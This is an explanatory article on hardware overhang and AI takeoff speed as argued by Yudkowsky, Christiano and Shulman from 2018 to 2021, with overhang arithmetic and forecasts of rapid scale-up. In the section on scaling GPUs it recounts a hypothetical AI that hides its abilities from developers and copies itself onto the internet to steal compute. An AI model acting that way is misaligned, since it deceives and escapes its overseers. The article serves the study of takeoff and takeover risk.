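# Hardware overhang in the Yudkowsky–Christiano debates on AI takeoff speed, 2018 to 2021

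## What a hardware overhang is and why it bears on takeoff speed

A hardware overhang is a stock of available computing power much larger than the best current AI systems use. Writers on AI also call it a compute overhang. The idea explains how AI might advance abruptly even while computers improve steadily. Suppose chips get cheaper every year but nobody knows how to build a capable AI. Unused computing power accumulates, and whoever finds the method can use all of it at once. The world then goes from weak AI to strong AI with little in between.

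From 2018 to 2021, three people argued over the speed of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, expected a sudden jump, and had defended that view against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI when the argument began, expected steady acceleration, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the dispute, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) with Nick Bostrom, largely sided with Christiano. MIRI (2013) had already thanked Shulman for guest posts when it published the 2008 debate as a book.

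The exchange began on 24 February 2018, when Christiano (2018) published the essay *Takeoff speeds* on his personal blog. Yudkowsky made only short comments at the time. He replied in full on 14 September 2021, working through the essay section by section in a chat room, and then debated Christiano there the same night. According to MIRI's (2021) index, Shulman and Yudkowsky had a separate exchange on 21 and 22 September, and Christiano and Yudkowsky kept returning to the argument until 27 November. MIRI began publishing the logs that November.

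The word "overhang" is rare in the essay and the chats. The debaters talked about budgets, scaling up, and how soon someone would build a cruder version of a powerful system. Later readers recognised a dispute about overhang in these passages, but the vocabulary for it comes mostly from other sources.

### Origins of the term

*Implications of a software-limited singularity*, which Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented at a philosophy and computing conference in Munich in October 2010, challenged a popular forecast. The forecast was roughly that cheap processors will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades, that programmers will then work out the software within another two decades, and that human-level AI should therefore exist before 2060. The middle step is weak because programmers could have fast enough hardware and still not know how to program a mind.

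Sandberg (2010) set out the talk's reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress in the field depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year would probably not outdo a thousand people working for ten.

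If hardware is the limiting factor, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough machine. That machine already strains their budget, so they have little left for running more copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the limiting factor, hardware keeps improving long after it is sufficient, and the eventual inventors have enough spare capacity to run many copies, or faster or bigger ones, straight away. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that AI should come fairly smoothly if it comes early and sharply if it comes late, and that a late but smooth arrival is hard to argue for coherently.

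The argument's conclusion depends on which ingredient is scarce, so someone on either side of the later debate could accept the argument. Sandberg's evidence about which one is scarce is dated, because he wrote before deep learning tied AI progress much more closely to compute.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea a wider audience. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, described a "computing overhang" in which human-level software arrives late, into a world full of cheap processors. Copies spread across those processors until AIs outnumber people, and each might think thousands or millions of times faster than a human being. In his book *Superintelligence*, of the same year, Bostrom put the speed of improvement into a simple formula:

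rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much the system resists that effort. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the chapter's view that hardware may have low recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it.

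A commenter immediately objected in the discussion under that guide, asking why a project would reach human level without having already bought a great deal of hardware, if hardware is cheap, useful and can partly substitute for good software. Another replied that the right algorithm might be so different from its predecessors that it does not work at all until it suddenly does, in which case earlier projects would have had nothing worth scaling. The second commenter acknowledged that the sudden jump in the algorithm would then need its own explanation, which the overhang does not provide. Much of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky seven years later follows the same pattern.

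### Training a system and running it

By the time of the debate, the term had several meanings. *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software arrives. It contrasts this with a world where the software comes first, so the earliest powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a later forum post, recommends dropping the term unless the speaker defines it. Its writer had asked friends what it meant, and the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. That definition is nearly useless, because a very small amount of hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good methods. The post instead proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the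 largest training runs.

These definitions describe two kinds of overhang. A **training overhang** exists when the largest training runs could quickly be made much larger. Training is the one-off computation that produces a system, so using this overhang yields a more capable system than anyone had before. A **run-time overhang** exists when the owners of a finished system could immediately run very many copies of it or run it much faster. The system would then do more work, but its own ability would stay the same. Sandberg in 2010, Muehlhauser and Bostrom in 2014 and AI Impacts in 2018 all mainly meant the run-time kind.

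Heavy spending on training uses up the training overhang but enlarges the run-time overhang. A laboratory that spends everything it can raise on one enormous training run has no training overhang left. It may still have a large run-time overhang, because training a modern system takes far more computation than running a single copy of it, and the training computer is still there when the run ends. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a simple example: if developers train on ten times as much data in the same number of days, they need a supercomputer ten times as large, and that machine can then run ten times as many inferences, meaning individual uses of the trained system. So Sandberg's hardware-limited history, in which the builders of the first human-level AI have barely enough computing power to run it, does not carry over neatly to systems of this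 type.

### Measuring the reserve

The size of an overhang is a ratio:

overhang factor = compute a project could obtain soon / compute it uses now

The numerator leaves out most of the world's chips. *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that what matters for a forecast is how much hardware a laboratory is using and how much it could use if it wanted to. "Soon" has to mean something like months, because capacity that a project could get only by waiting for new factories is part of ordinary hardware growth.

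In an illustrative example, two hypothetical projects could each raise $10 billion if they had something impressive to show investors. The example also has the price of compute halving every two years, and each project finding a method that gets a hundred times as much out of the same compute.

| | Small project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | $10 million | $5 billion |
| Compute obtainable soon | $10 billion | $10 billion |
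| Overhang factor | 1,000 | 2 |
| Time for falling prices alone to give the same increase | about 20 years | 2 years |
| Total gain from the new method at full scale | 100,000-fold | 200-fold |

In the small project, the method first appears in a weak system, perhaps a curiosity. Some months later the project runs it on a thousand times the compute, skipping the intermediate systems that two decades of falling prices would otherwise have produced one by one. In the large project, the first full-scale trial already shows most of what the method can do, because the project can double its compute only once more. The hundredfold improvement is a jump even there. An overhang multiplies the effect of a discovery, but a sufficiently good discovery can produce a discontinuity (a jump far above what the earlier trend would have produced in the same time) without an overhang.

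Researchers have studied how capability grows with compute by measuring scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. In the simplest form of these laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. A 1,000-fold increase therefore gives three such cuts, and a twofold increase gives about three tenths of one.

The factor depends on whether the denominator is spending on a field's leading systems or on a single new idea. If the leading systems cost $5 billion, the factor for the field is 2, but someone may test a new idea in a $10 million experiment, and the factor for that idea is 1,000. Christiano's argument that heavy spending leaves little reserve is about the field as a whole, while Yudkowsky's worry is that a single new method could be scaled up at once.

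### Two starting points for takeoff

Bostrom and Christiano defined takeoff differently. Bostrom meant the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Christiano's definition starts earlier. He expected AI systems well short of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) to be changing the world already, and he wanted a test that would reflect those changes.

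By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. At about 3% growth a year, the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. An economy that doubled in sixteen years, then eight, then four, then two, then one would pass the test. In a fast takeoff, decisive AI arrives without this gradual acceleration. In 2021, Yudkowsky mainly expected a fast takeoff, with growth staying near its usual rate until AI abruptly ended the world.

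AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked historical estimates of world output for failures of this test, meaning any doubling not preceded by one that took at most four times as long. It found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The rarity of such cases gives some support to Christiano's default, but the estimates for such remote periods are sparse reconstructions, and a pattern over millennia is weak evidence about what a new technology could do in a year.

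Many readers took "slow takeoff" to mean that powerful AI was a long way off. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, had read it that way for a long time. Raemon preferred the words "smooth" and "sharp", and thought a smooth takeoff might well finish at an earlier date because AI would be speeding up AI development throughout. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the situation to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still lethal. Tom Davidson, whose forecast it reviews, expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Christiano's slow takeoff likewise means a few years of extreme change, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

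The choice of starting point also determines which kind of overhang matters. Bostrom measures takeoff from the first human-level system, so the relevant overhang is in run-time hardware, which decides whether the world gets a handful of such systems or millions. For Christiano, the important years come earlier, and a training overhang matters more. His slow takeoff needs a period in which weaker systems spread through the economy and double its output over four years. If one discovery lets a project skip those systems by enlarging its training run a thousandfold in a few months, there may be no time for that doubling, even if chip prices fall smoothly throughout.

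A fast takeoff could also happen in other ways. Muehlhauser and Bostrom listed overhang alongside recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at designing AI repeatedly improves its own design, faster each time. Yudkowsky relied heavily on self-improvement in his argument. Evidence that the training reserve is small therefore weakens the case for a fast takeoff but does not refute it.

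## Christiano and Shulman: heavy spending leaves little room for a jump

In 2018, Christiano argued against a sudden jump on the grounds that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than to do it well, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds a really powerful one. He thought the worse version would be nearly as useful, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. The really powerful system would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had already transformed.

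Christiano replied that people will see AGI coming and invest heavily in it. Nobody would have paid for the intermediate versions if AGI appeared as a side effect of other work. Heavy investment should leave few cheap ways to make large improvements. As Scott Alexander paraphrases the argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if a trivial change would make an AI company's product ten times better, the company will make it.

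Christiano reasoned in the same way about universality, a system's ability to keep learning on its own, given enough time, up to arbitrarily high levels. Some people expect a leap when AI first acquires it. Christiano's answer, reproduced in the log of his September chat with Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), was that universality is so helpful that designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. He suspected that researchers in 2018 could already have built universal AIs, but had not because the results would have been very slow and no better at the tasks people cared about. If he was right, universality would first appear in weak, expensive systems and improve from there.

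### Half the money, six months earlier

The essay's "Train vs. test" section comes closest to a claim about training overhang. In it, Christiano argued against the idea that scaling up a trained model would introduce a jump. If investors would give a project $X for an AGI capable of taking over the world, he argued, then spending half that sum six months earlier on an AGI that could only transform the world was "almost certainly" a good investment, because its owner would collect six months of enormous profits. He added that a rival could have spent less money earlier on a system with a large military advantage, and used it to take the later project's assets.

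Christiano went back only one step. If the same reasoning held at every earlier step, spending would follow a simple rule:

spending n half-years before the final project = $X / 2ⁿ

If X is $10 billion, someone spends $5 billion six months before, $2.5 billion a year before, and about $10 million five years before. At constant prices, the leading project can then roughly double its compute within six months, an overhang factor of 2. A project that went straight from $10 million to $10 billion would skip nine intermediate training runs that investors had not funded. The rule becomes less plausible further back, when systems are weaker and profits much less certain.

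Even a single step depends on several conditions. The half-price system has to earn back its cost, investors have to expect this in advance, and its owner has to be able to sell its services within months. The method also has to be at least six months old, because nobody could have trained the cheaper version half a year ago using a method discovered last month. So the $X/2 argument counts against a large unused reserve behind a known method, but not behind a new one.

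Christiano relied on a separate judgement for new methods, which was that a "secret sauce" (one insight without which nothing works) has been uncommon in the history of technology. Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that the $X/2 sentence makes "a kind of sense" to someone who has already dismissed thresholds and runaway self-improvement, but he had dismissed neither.

### What Christiano wrote about overhang

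Christiano did not describe any of this in terms of overhang. The word does not appear in his short post announcing the essay, the essay passages that Yudkowsky quoted in 2021, or the chat that followed. In the essay, Christiano replies to nine arguments for fast takeoff, none of which is hardware overhang. Reading the $X/2 passage as a denial of training overhang is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, because a project that can only double its spending has little in reserve, but the passage is about money and profit and contains no estimate of idle hardware.

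Alexander uses the word "overhang" to mean latent abilities rather than spare processors. Christiano had argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. Alexander called this unused potential an "overhang" and explained that, in Christiano's view, AI companies would leave none because they care about usefulness.

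Christiano's announcement also pointed readers to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published a day before the essay. It does not use the word "overhang" either, but it makes the argument most explicitly. In response to people who expect outsized gains from giving an AI a bigger "brain", AI Impacts argued that if hardware were such a cheap way to improve performance, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of AGI, since they would have no reason to wait. AI Impacts allowed for an exception if the opportunity itself appeared suddenly, for instance through the discovery of a single powerful algorithm. It listed a separate section on jumps caused by hardware as "forthcoming".

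### Competing with trillions of dollars

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky suggested a version of the argument to Christiano. If AI improved sharply at the board game Go because DeepMind suddenly spent far more on it than anyone had before, Christiano would say that AGI cannot happen the same way, because by then everybody will be spending all they can. Christiano agreed and split the argument into two predictions. The first is that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. The second is that people will spend so much on every technology relevant to AGI that the shortage of skilled workers will become the main limit.

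Christiano estimated that research and development spending at the time was roughly $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI, and he was betting on something more like trillions. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research while chip manufacturers expanded massively and bid up the price of their inputs. Anyone arriving late with a clever idea would have to compete with an industry that had put trillions into research over the years. When Yudkowsky asked why hundreds of billions would not be enough, Christiano agreed that pulling ahead would be hard at that level too, though still possible.

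This spending reduces the room for a jump. Money for training raises the amount of compute in use, which lowers the overhang factor, and money for researchers uses up the easy improvements in method. But a high research budget alone does not show that the hardware overhang is small, because a field with many researchers and small machines might have few easy ideas left and still have a large overhang.

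Christiano thought individual teams would "all the time" have systems that suddenly start working once somebody tells them the right trick. He did not expect this at the state of the art, where teams have already found the easy gains. He also allowed that a newcomer improving faster than the leaders could win by a wide margin, depending largely on whether it launched while its product was still slightly worse than the competition or waited until it was far ahead. He bet on the earlier launch.

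In the comments under the log, Christiano explained how large a jump would surprise him. He would not be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year. But he would call it crazy if someone spent $1 billion and then generated $100 billion a year in revenue.

### When Christiano would expect a jump

Christiano said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from "$100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year". That year's spending would be ten times all previous spending combined. If the cumulative total had been doubling every two years, it would grow as much in that one year as it normally would in about seven. Investors could do this only if they had been holding back money they could have spent, which would be a financial version of a training overhang.

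Another exception concerns AI that people do not use. Christiano normally expected AI to take over AI research gradually, doubling the speed of the whole field at some point, doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. But if people refused to use AI for this work, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started, he thought a hard takeoff "very likely". Suddenly using the AI's accumulated abilities would have the same effect as suddenly using idle hardware.

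The prediction also depends on the date. Yudkowsky asked whether it would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that if this meant something as extreme as a Dyson sphere (a structure built around a star to capture its energy), his prediction would have been wrong, because some of its important assumptions would have failed. Investment on the scale he imagined takes time to build up. This implies almost the opposite of Sandberg's 2010 conclusion that early AI should arrive smoothly and late AI sharply. Christiano expected investors to use new hardware over the years, so it would not pile up.

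With so many conditions attached, it is less surprising that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance. Alexander had not realised Christiano's estimate was that high until they talked, and remarks that Christiano is the leading gradualist only in a relative sense. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, about the same as Christiano did. Christiano also proposed a sign to watch for in advance. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, he described the slow view as one in which general AI systems bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year in the years before growth becomes explosive.

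### Shulman's forecast

Shulman agreed with Christiano about discontinuities but expected the last stage to be extremely fast. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Yudkowsky took Shulman to expect a long economic boom, and Shulman warned that Yudkowsky might be confusing Shulman's views with Christiano's. Shulman thought that a great deal of economic value would "leak out" early, from systems with worse general intelligence than people but with advantages such as much more experience. Once AI was broadly at human level, he expected an intelligence explosion in less than a year, with AI improving AI at an increasing rate. Such a takeoff could still pass Christiano's test if the weaker systems had already doubled world output over four years.

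The early value matters because it would pay for the investment that uses up the reserve. Yudkowsky doubted that regulators would let AI earn much. Shulman replied by going through the American economy sector by sector. He said manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already permitted robotic factories. In warehouses, the main obstacle was the robots' software. Software development was worth close to half a trillion dollars, and its internal work was almost unregulated. He thought highly capable chatbots could more than double GDP if they were used in sales or to coach manual workers through skilled jobs. He also predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates, and that spending on larger models would keep rising, though more slowly than when a model cost less than $1 million.

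Shulman argued that growth trends are reliable even though people make mistakes, because people made such mistakes during the past growth that the trends measure. One of his examples was the failure, over the previous decade, to scale up neural networks until money became the constraint. In other words, the field had left a training overhang unused for years. But this example also weakens the premise that developers will promptly use any reserve worth using.

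Shulman joined a later discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and described "crazy scale-up at the end" as part of his default expectation. He expected AI to help improve both hardware and software, with each improvement speeding up the next. He thought it unlikely that a secret algorithm would also produce an unprecedented leap, without cruder predecessors, at exactly the same time, and called this a "separate, additional miracle". He argued that in the past, with thousands or millions of people contributing ideas, a few discoveries had not dominated the whole, including in computer science.

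Shulman also told Yudkowsky that he would change his mind if he saw a huge kink in the performance graphs for automated programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The kink would have to come from a local discovery rather than from more resources. Shulman already expected a rapid expansion of compute, so that would not count against his view.

### A million copies on the training cluster

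The run-time overhang that heavy training spending leaves behind could be very large. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, estimated its size from Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta trained on a cluster of about 24,000 graphics chips. A single Nvidia H100 chip can produce about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second with a model like this. If each copy works at 40 tokens a second, one chip can run 50 copies:

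24,000 chips × 2,000 tokens per second / 40 tokens per second per copy = 1,200,000 copies

If the same ratios held for an AGI, its owners could run more than a million copies as soon as training ended. devrandom expected that the copies together might amount to a superintelligence, partly because identical copies can understand each other's output and share any later training.

Tom Davidson made a similar toy calculation in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*. He found that the training hardware could run 40 million forward passes a second. A forward pass is one run of the network, which in a language model produces about one token. By comparison, only hundreds of people were working in AI laboratories to advance the best systems. He cautioned that an early AGI might need roughly a thousand passes of step-by-step thinking to match what a good researcher produces quickly. The hardware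 could then still complete 40,000 such pieces of thinking every second.

The 2018 AI Impacts article also contains the main reply to this worry. Almost all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, but this does not normally cause sudden jumps. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each of them it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Similarly, developers could already have run huge numbers of copies of the AI that came just before AGI. AI Impacts concluded that copying may amplify a discontinuity but could hardly create one. It was less sure about the specific argument from reusing training hardware, and thought it might have missed a stronger form of it. devrandom's own counterpoint supports the reply. A group of weaker models might reach AGI-level performance together, earlier and at a higher cost per copy, which would leave less spare hardware by the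 time a single model could do it.

The reply depends on how much useful work each copy of the previous model could do. As a rough calculation, suppose that model came out six months earlier on a cluster half the size, and each copy needed as much compute as a copy of the new model. Its owners could have run 600,000 copies, compared with 1.2 million of the new model. If an old copy does 90% as much useful work as a new one, the total work rises by a factor of about 2.2. If an old copy keeps getting stuck without human help and does only 1% as much, the total rises by a factor of 200.

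Earlier copies are therefore reassuring only if they could already do most of the work. That condition depends on Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, which Yudkowsky called "a massively invalid reasoning step".

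## Yudkowsky: a new method could be scaled up at once

Yudkowsky rejected that step because a system with nearly all the right ideas may have almost none of the effect. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably exist first, but its results might not persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling it up.

Late on the night of his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky described the system he expected to end the world. It would be "the first thing that scaled with compute", the first to reach "the real core of generality", the first whose self-improvements set off a chain reaction, or some combination of these. Christiano called all these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet against them.

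### Adding a hundred times the GPUs

Yudkowsky's most concrete scenario begins with a project that has assembled the parts of a general intelligence, including perception, a library of concepts, a memory for events and a memory for skills. He supposed that chimpanzees have all of these, and that adding some ability to reflect gives a human mind. Unlike evolution, the project can then make the working brain a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many GPUs (the graphics chips that run most modern AI), and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. The enlarged system has more brainpower than went into designing it, so it can design a substantially smarter successor.

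In another version, DeepMind uses an AI internally on a dozen experiments. The developers have the next generation of the AI work on its own design, get excited by the result, and give the system ten times the GPU time while they argue about whether to warn anyone. The system becomes more general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and builds a copy elsewhere on the internet that steals more GPUs. Yudkowsky offered these stories as counterexamples to the claim that gradual improvements in design must have gradual effects, and he warned readers not to treat any one of them as the basis of his whole view.

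Yudkowsky did not call any of this an "overhang", but his scenarios depend on one. A project can quickly scale up to a hundred times as many GPUs only if those GPUs exist, somebody will pay for them, and the project has been using at most a hundredth of what it could get, which is an overhang factor of at least 100. Training the larger brain would use a training overhang, and running many copies of it would use a run-time overhang. The 10,000-fold speed-up is less clearly an overhang, because it may come from electronics being faster than neurons.

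The unused compute also has to be available to a new method. Yudkowsky thought AGI would take at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four, rather than just "Stack More Layers", his name for enlarging existing networks. So he could accept that companies would spend heavily on known methods and still expect plenty of unused compute to be available for the next one.

Christiano's most direct answer came in the later September chats with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He expected that all experiments would eventually run close to the limit of what developers could afford, so that a new method "won't be able to afford to go 10x bigger". He said that spending a hundred times more is easy when that means $1 million, harder when it means $100 million, and at $10 billion would happen only for the most important tasks. He admitted that spending was still growing too fast in 2021 for this to hold, and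 that the next few years might be the ones that mattered. His exception for the most important tasks is also a problem for his argument, since AGI would presumably be one of them.

Christiano said he would be very surprised if, within a few years, one clever innovation did more good than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky asked about the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano looked up the original paper and found that the design had cut the compute needed for translation by a factor of about 100 for English to German and 10 for English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view but thought such gains would keep shrinking as the field grew, while Yudkowsky expected more of them.

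### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in design can have a huge effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but less than 10% of their impact on the world. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained the ability to master metallurgy, chemistry and nuclear physics together. He concluded that some small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must pay off in many fields at once. He saw something similar in business, where no forerunner with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas had grown to even a tenth of Amazon's size.

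Yudkowsky partly accepted Christiano's reply that AI developers select for usefulness while evolution did not. He agreed that progress should look somewhat different when people aim for generality, and that gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by small corrections, might follow a more gradual path than evolution did. But he thought Christiano had only explained why AI might differ from the human case, and had assumed that the difference would make progress smooth.

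Shulman thought bigger brains and stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture could explain the human case without any fundamental innovation in the brain's software. Cotra then asked why Yudkowsky, who seemed open to brain size being the main difference, was not more open to AGI arriving through steady work on existing methods. Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not need new materials to do something no earlier machine had done.

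If brain size was the main difference between humans and chimpanzees, that could support either side. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. If a threefold enlargement is enough to explain the difference in ability, a project with a large reserve of compute could make a large jump in capability just by using it. But a field that enlarges its best systems every year would already have used that reserve, and would pass through the intermediate sizes on the way.

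### A chain reaction

Christiano had argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work like that, and gave the example of a nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before:

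neutrons after n generations = starting neutrons × kⁿ

At k = 0.999, less than 0.01% of the starting number remains after 10,000 generations. At k = 1.001, the number has grown about 22,000-fold, even though the two reactors are almost identical in design. Yudkowsky thought that, in the same way, an AI whose improvements to itself almost sustain further improvement may achieve very little. It would still count as the mediocre version that Christiano predicted, but it might come only a month or an hour before the great version.

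Christiano answered that if some system could explode in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosion would have started then. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was improving about as fast as they were, and saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds.

The reactor arithmetic gives Christiano some support. At k = 1.001, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. A neutron generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, so the doubling is still fast. But if each round of AI improvement took a week, the first doubling would take more than 13 years. A sudden takeoff therefore requires either that k rise well above 1 soon after reaching it or that the rounds be very short. Spare compute might do both. A project that could multiply its GPUs by ten in a single purchase might go from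 just below the threshold to far above it, skipping the slow growth in between.

### Profits that never arrive

Christiano's argument about investment depends on weaker AI earning a lot of money, or at least looking as if it will. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent most of this. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes years, and so do cheap robot builders where building houses is illegal. He suggested that the company that ends the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that regulators would normally not have approved it until a few years later. Some products do escape regulation, as Bitcoin did, but he thought they had to be designed cleverly enough to get around the authorities altogether.

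Christiano replied that AI could help people make things such as factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might not allow it, but he thought at least one probably would. Yudkowsky pointed out that every developed country rejects open borders, and said that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Christiano also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars in annual revenue just by redirecting existing technology research budgets.

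Even if Yudkowsky was right about regulation, it limits revenue more than investment. Christiano expected much of the money to be invested in the hope of future profits, and a company can fill a data centre with chips long before a regulator looks at anything the AI has designed. Yudkowsky did accept that the world would start to look a little more like the one Christiano described once developers put more than $50 billion into a single model, and much more like it at $10 trillion.

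### The edge of a rich field

After the first night's debate, Yudkowsky added that an AI industry could spend a trillion dollars while the system that mattered was "a weird prototype off to one side". He wrote that many technologies begin as unprecedented prototypes in the middle of big fields. People had spent far more on travelling machines in general than the Wright brothers spent on theirs, and the first atomic bomb came from a small corner of military research.

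As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's view ruled out anyone spending $1 billion on compute for the key path to AGI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought this would require everyone to know where the path was. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for things that people could discover but few yet know, and complained that Christiano's future contained none. He could imagine AGI coming from an approach that many people were already rushing to pursue, but he refused to assume this by default.

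Christiano thought a technique that helped with general problem-solving would also help with existing work in machine learning, because "it's all the same stuff". The well-funded part of the field would therefore want it early. Cotra, explaining his view, said the first aeroplane changed the travel industry only after decades of investment. On this reading, AI's equivalent of the first flight has already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, and AI is now going through the long improvement that follows.

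The comparison with aviation leaves out compute. The Wright brothers could not have built an airliner by buying a hundred times as many engines, but the owners of a crude AI that improves with scale might be able to make a comparable advance by adding chips, if enough were available. How long the crude stage lasts would then depend partly on how many chips were available.

### An algorithm that needs little compute

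Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, asked how the history of other technologies was relevant. He imagined a reachable algorithm, unlike current ones, that could do scientific reasoning at a human level "without requiring tons of compute". Whether one exists is a fact about the world, he argued, and he asked why AI Impacts' research on ship sizes and bridge lengths should make it less likely. If such an algorithm existed and people found it late, there would already be a very large hardware overhang when they did.

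Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought bridges and AI both depend on how easily people can understand and exploit the world, and on how competitive innovation is. Cotra said the historical research examines how often somebody finds a trick that greatly improves a technology that many people are already trying to improve. Shulman considered such leaps rare. He allowed that AI might pass a particular milestone during an unusually favourable period, like the one when researchers moved neural networks onto GPUs, but thought this would usually not happen.

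Yudkowsky strongly agreed with Bensinger. He compared Christiano and Shulman to observers at the dawn of humanity who study how high different species fly to work out whether one of them could leave the atmosphere. Bensinger is right that no number of past examples, such as bridges, could settle whether the algorithm exists. But past technologies do provide some evidence about how people discover things, including whether the first working version is usually poor.

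Ngo argued separately for a jump, suggesting that people may take a long time to notice big breakthroughs, "during which an overhang builds up". His example was AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. If more compute can replace an insight, growing compute will smooth out the delay. But if an insight is mainly a way to use compute, finding it later makes the jump bigger. With the price of compute halving every two years, a ten-year delay would put 32 times as much compute behind the same idea for the same money.

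Ngo thought modern AI might be moving towards the second case. He gave only about a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that less capable researchers should make fewer sudden breakthroughs, because great leaps such as nuclear weapons come from understanding more. Ngo agreed that people who could not make breakthroughs at all would not cause jumps, but he worried about people who can make them but spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. Working through the argument moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

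### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revived the case for a new method when most AI safety researchers expected large language models (LLMs) to lead to superintelligence. Byrnes, who studies what the brain's algorithms imply for AI safety, did not think they would. He argued that the human cortex runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. He guessed that an AI using a similar algorithm could be trained to human level and run on about one consumer gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for LLMs in 2022.

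At that rate, the compute that trained GPT-4 could train a thousand such systems. Byrnes expected the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them. He also thought the new method would look unimportant until very late, with zero to thirty person-years of research, and zero to two calendar years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence. His forecast, unlike Yudkowsky's, did not depend on the AI improving itself, though he thought it might.

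The heavy spending Christiano predicts does not prevent this kind of overhang, and could make it larger. Every data centre built for LLMs leaves less room to scale LLMs further, but it can also run whatever method replaces them, if that method works on the same chips.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the main reply in the comments. He expected weaker versions of the new method to come first, perhaps combined with LLMs, and expected developers to run them on huge clusters while they were still inefficient. He thought that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would have used a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research. He also thought it would take a while to get from a system a thousand times less efficient than the brain to one that was as efficient. But he accepted that scaling up could be quick if the big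 data centres were still there.

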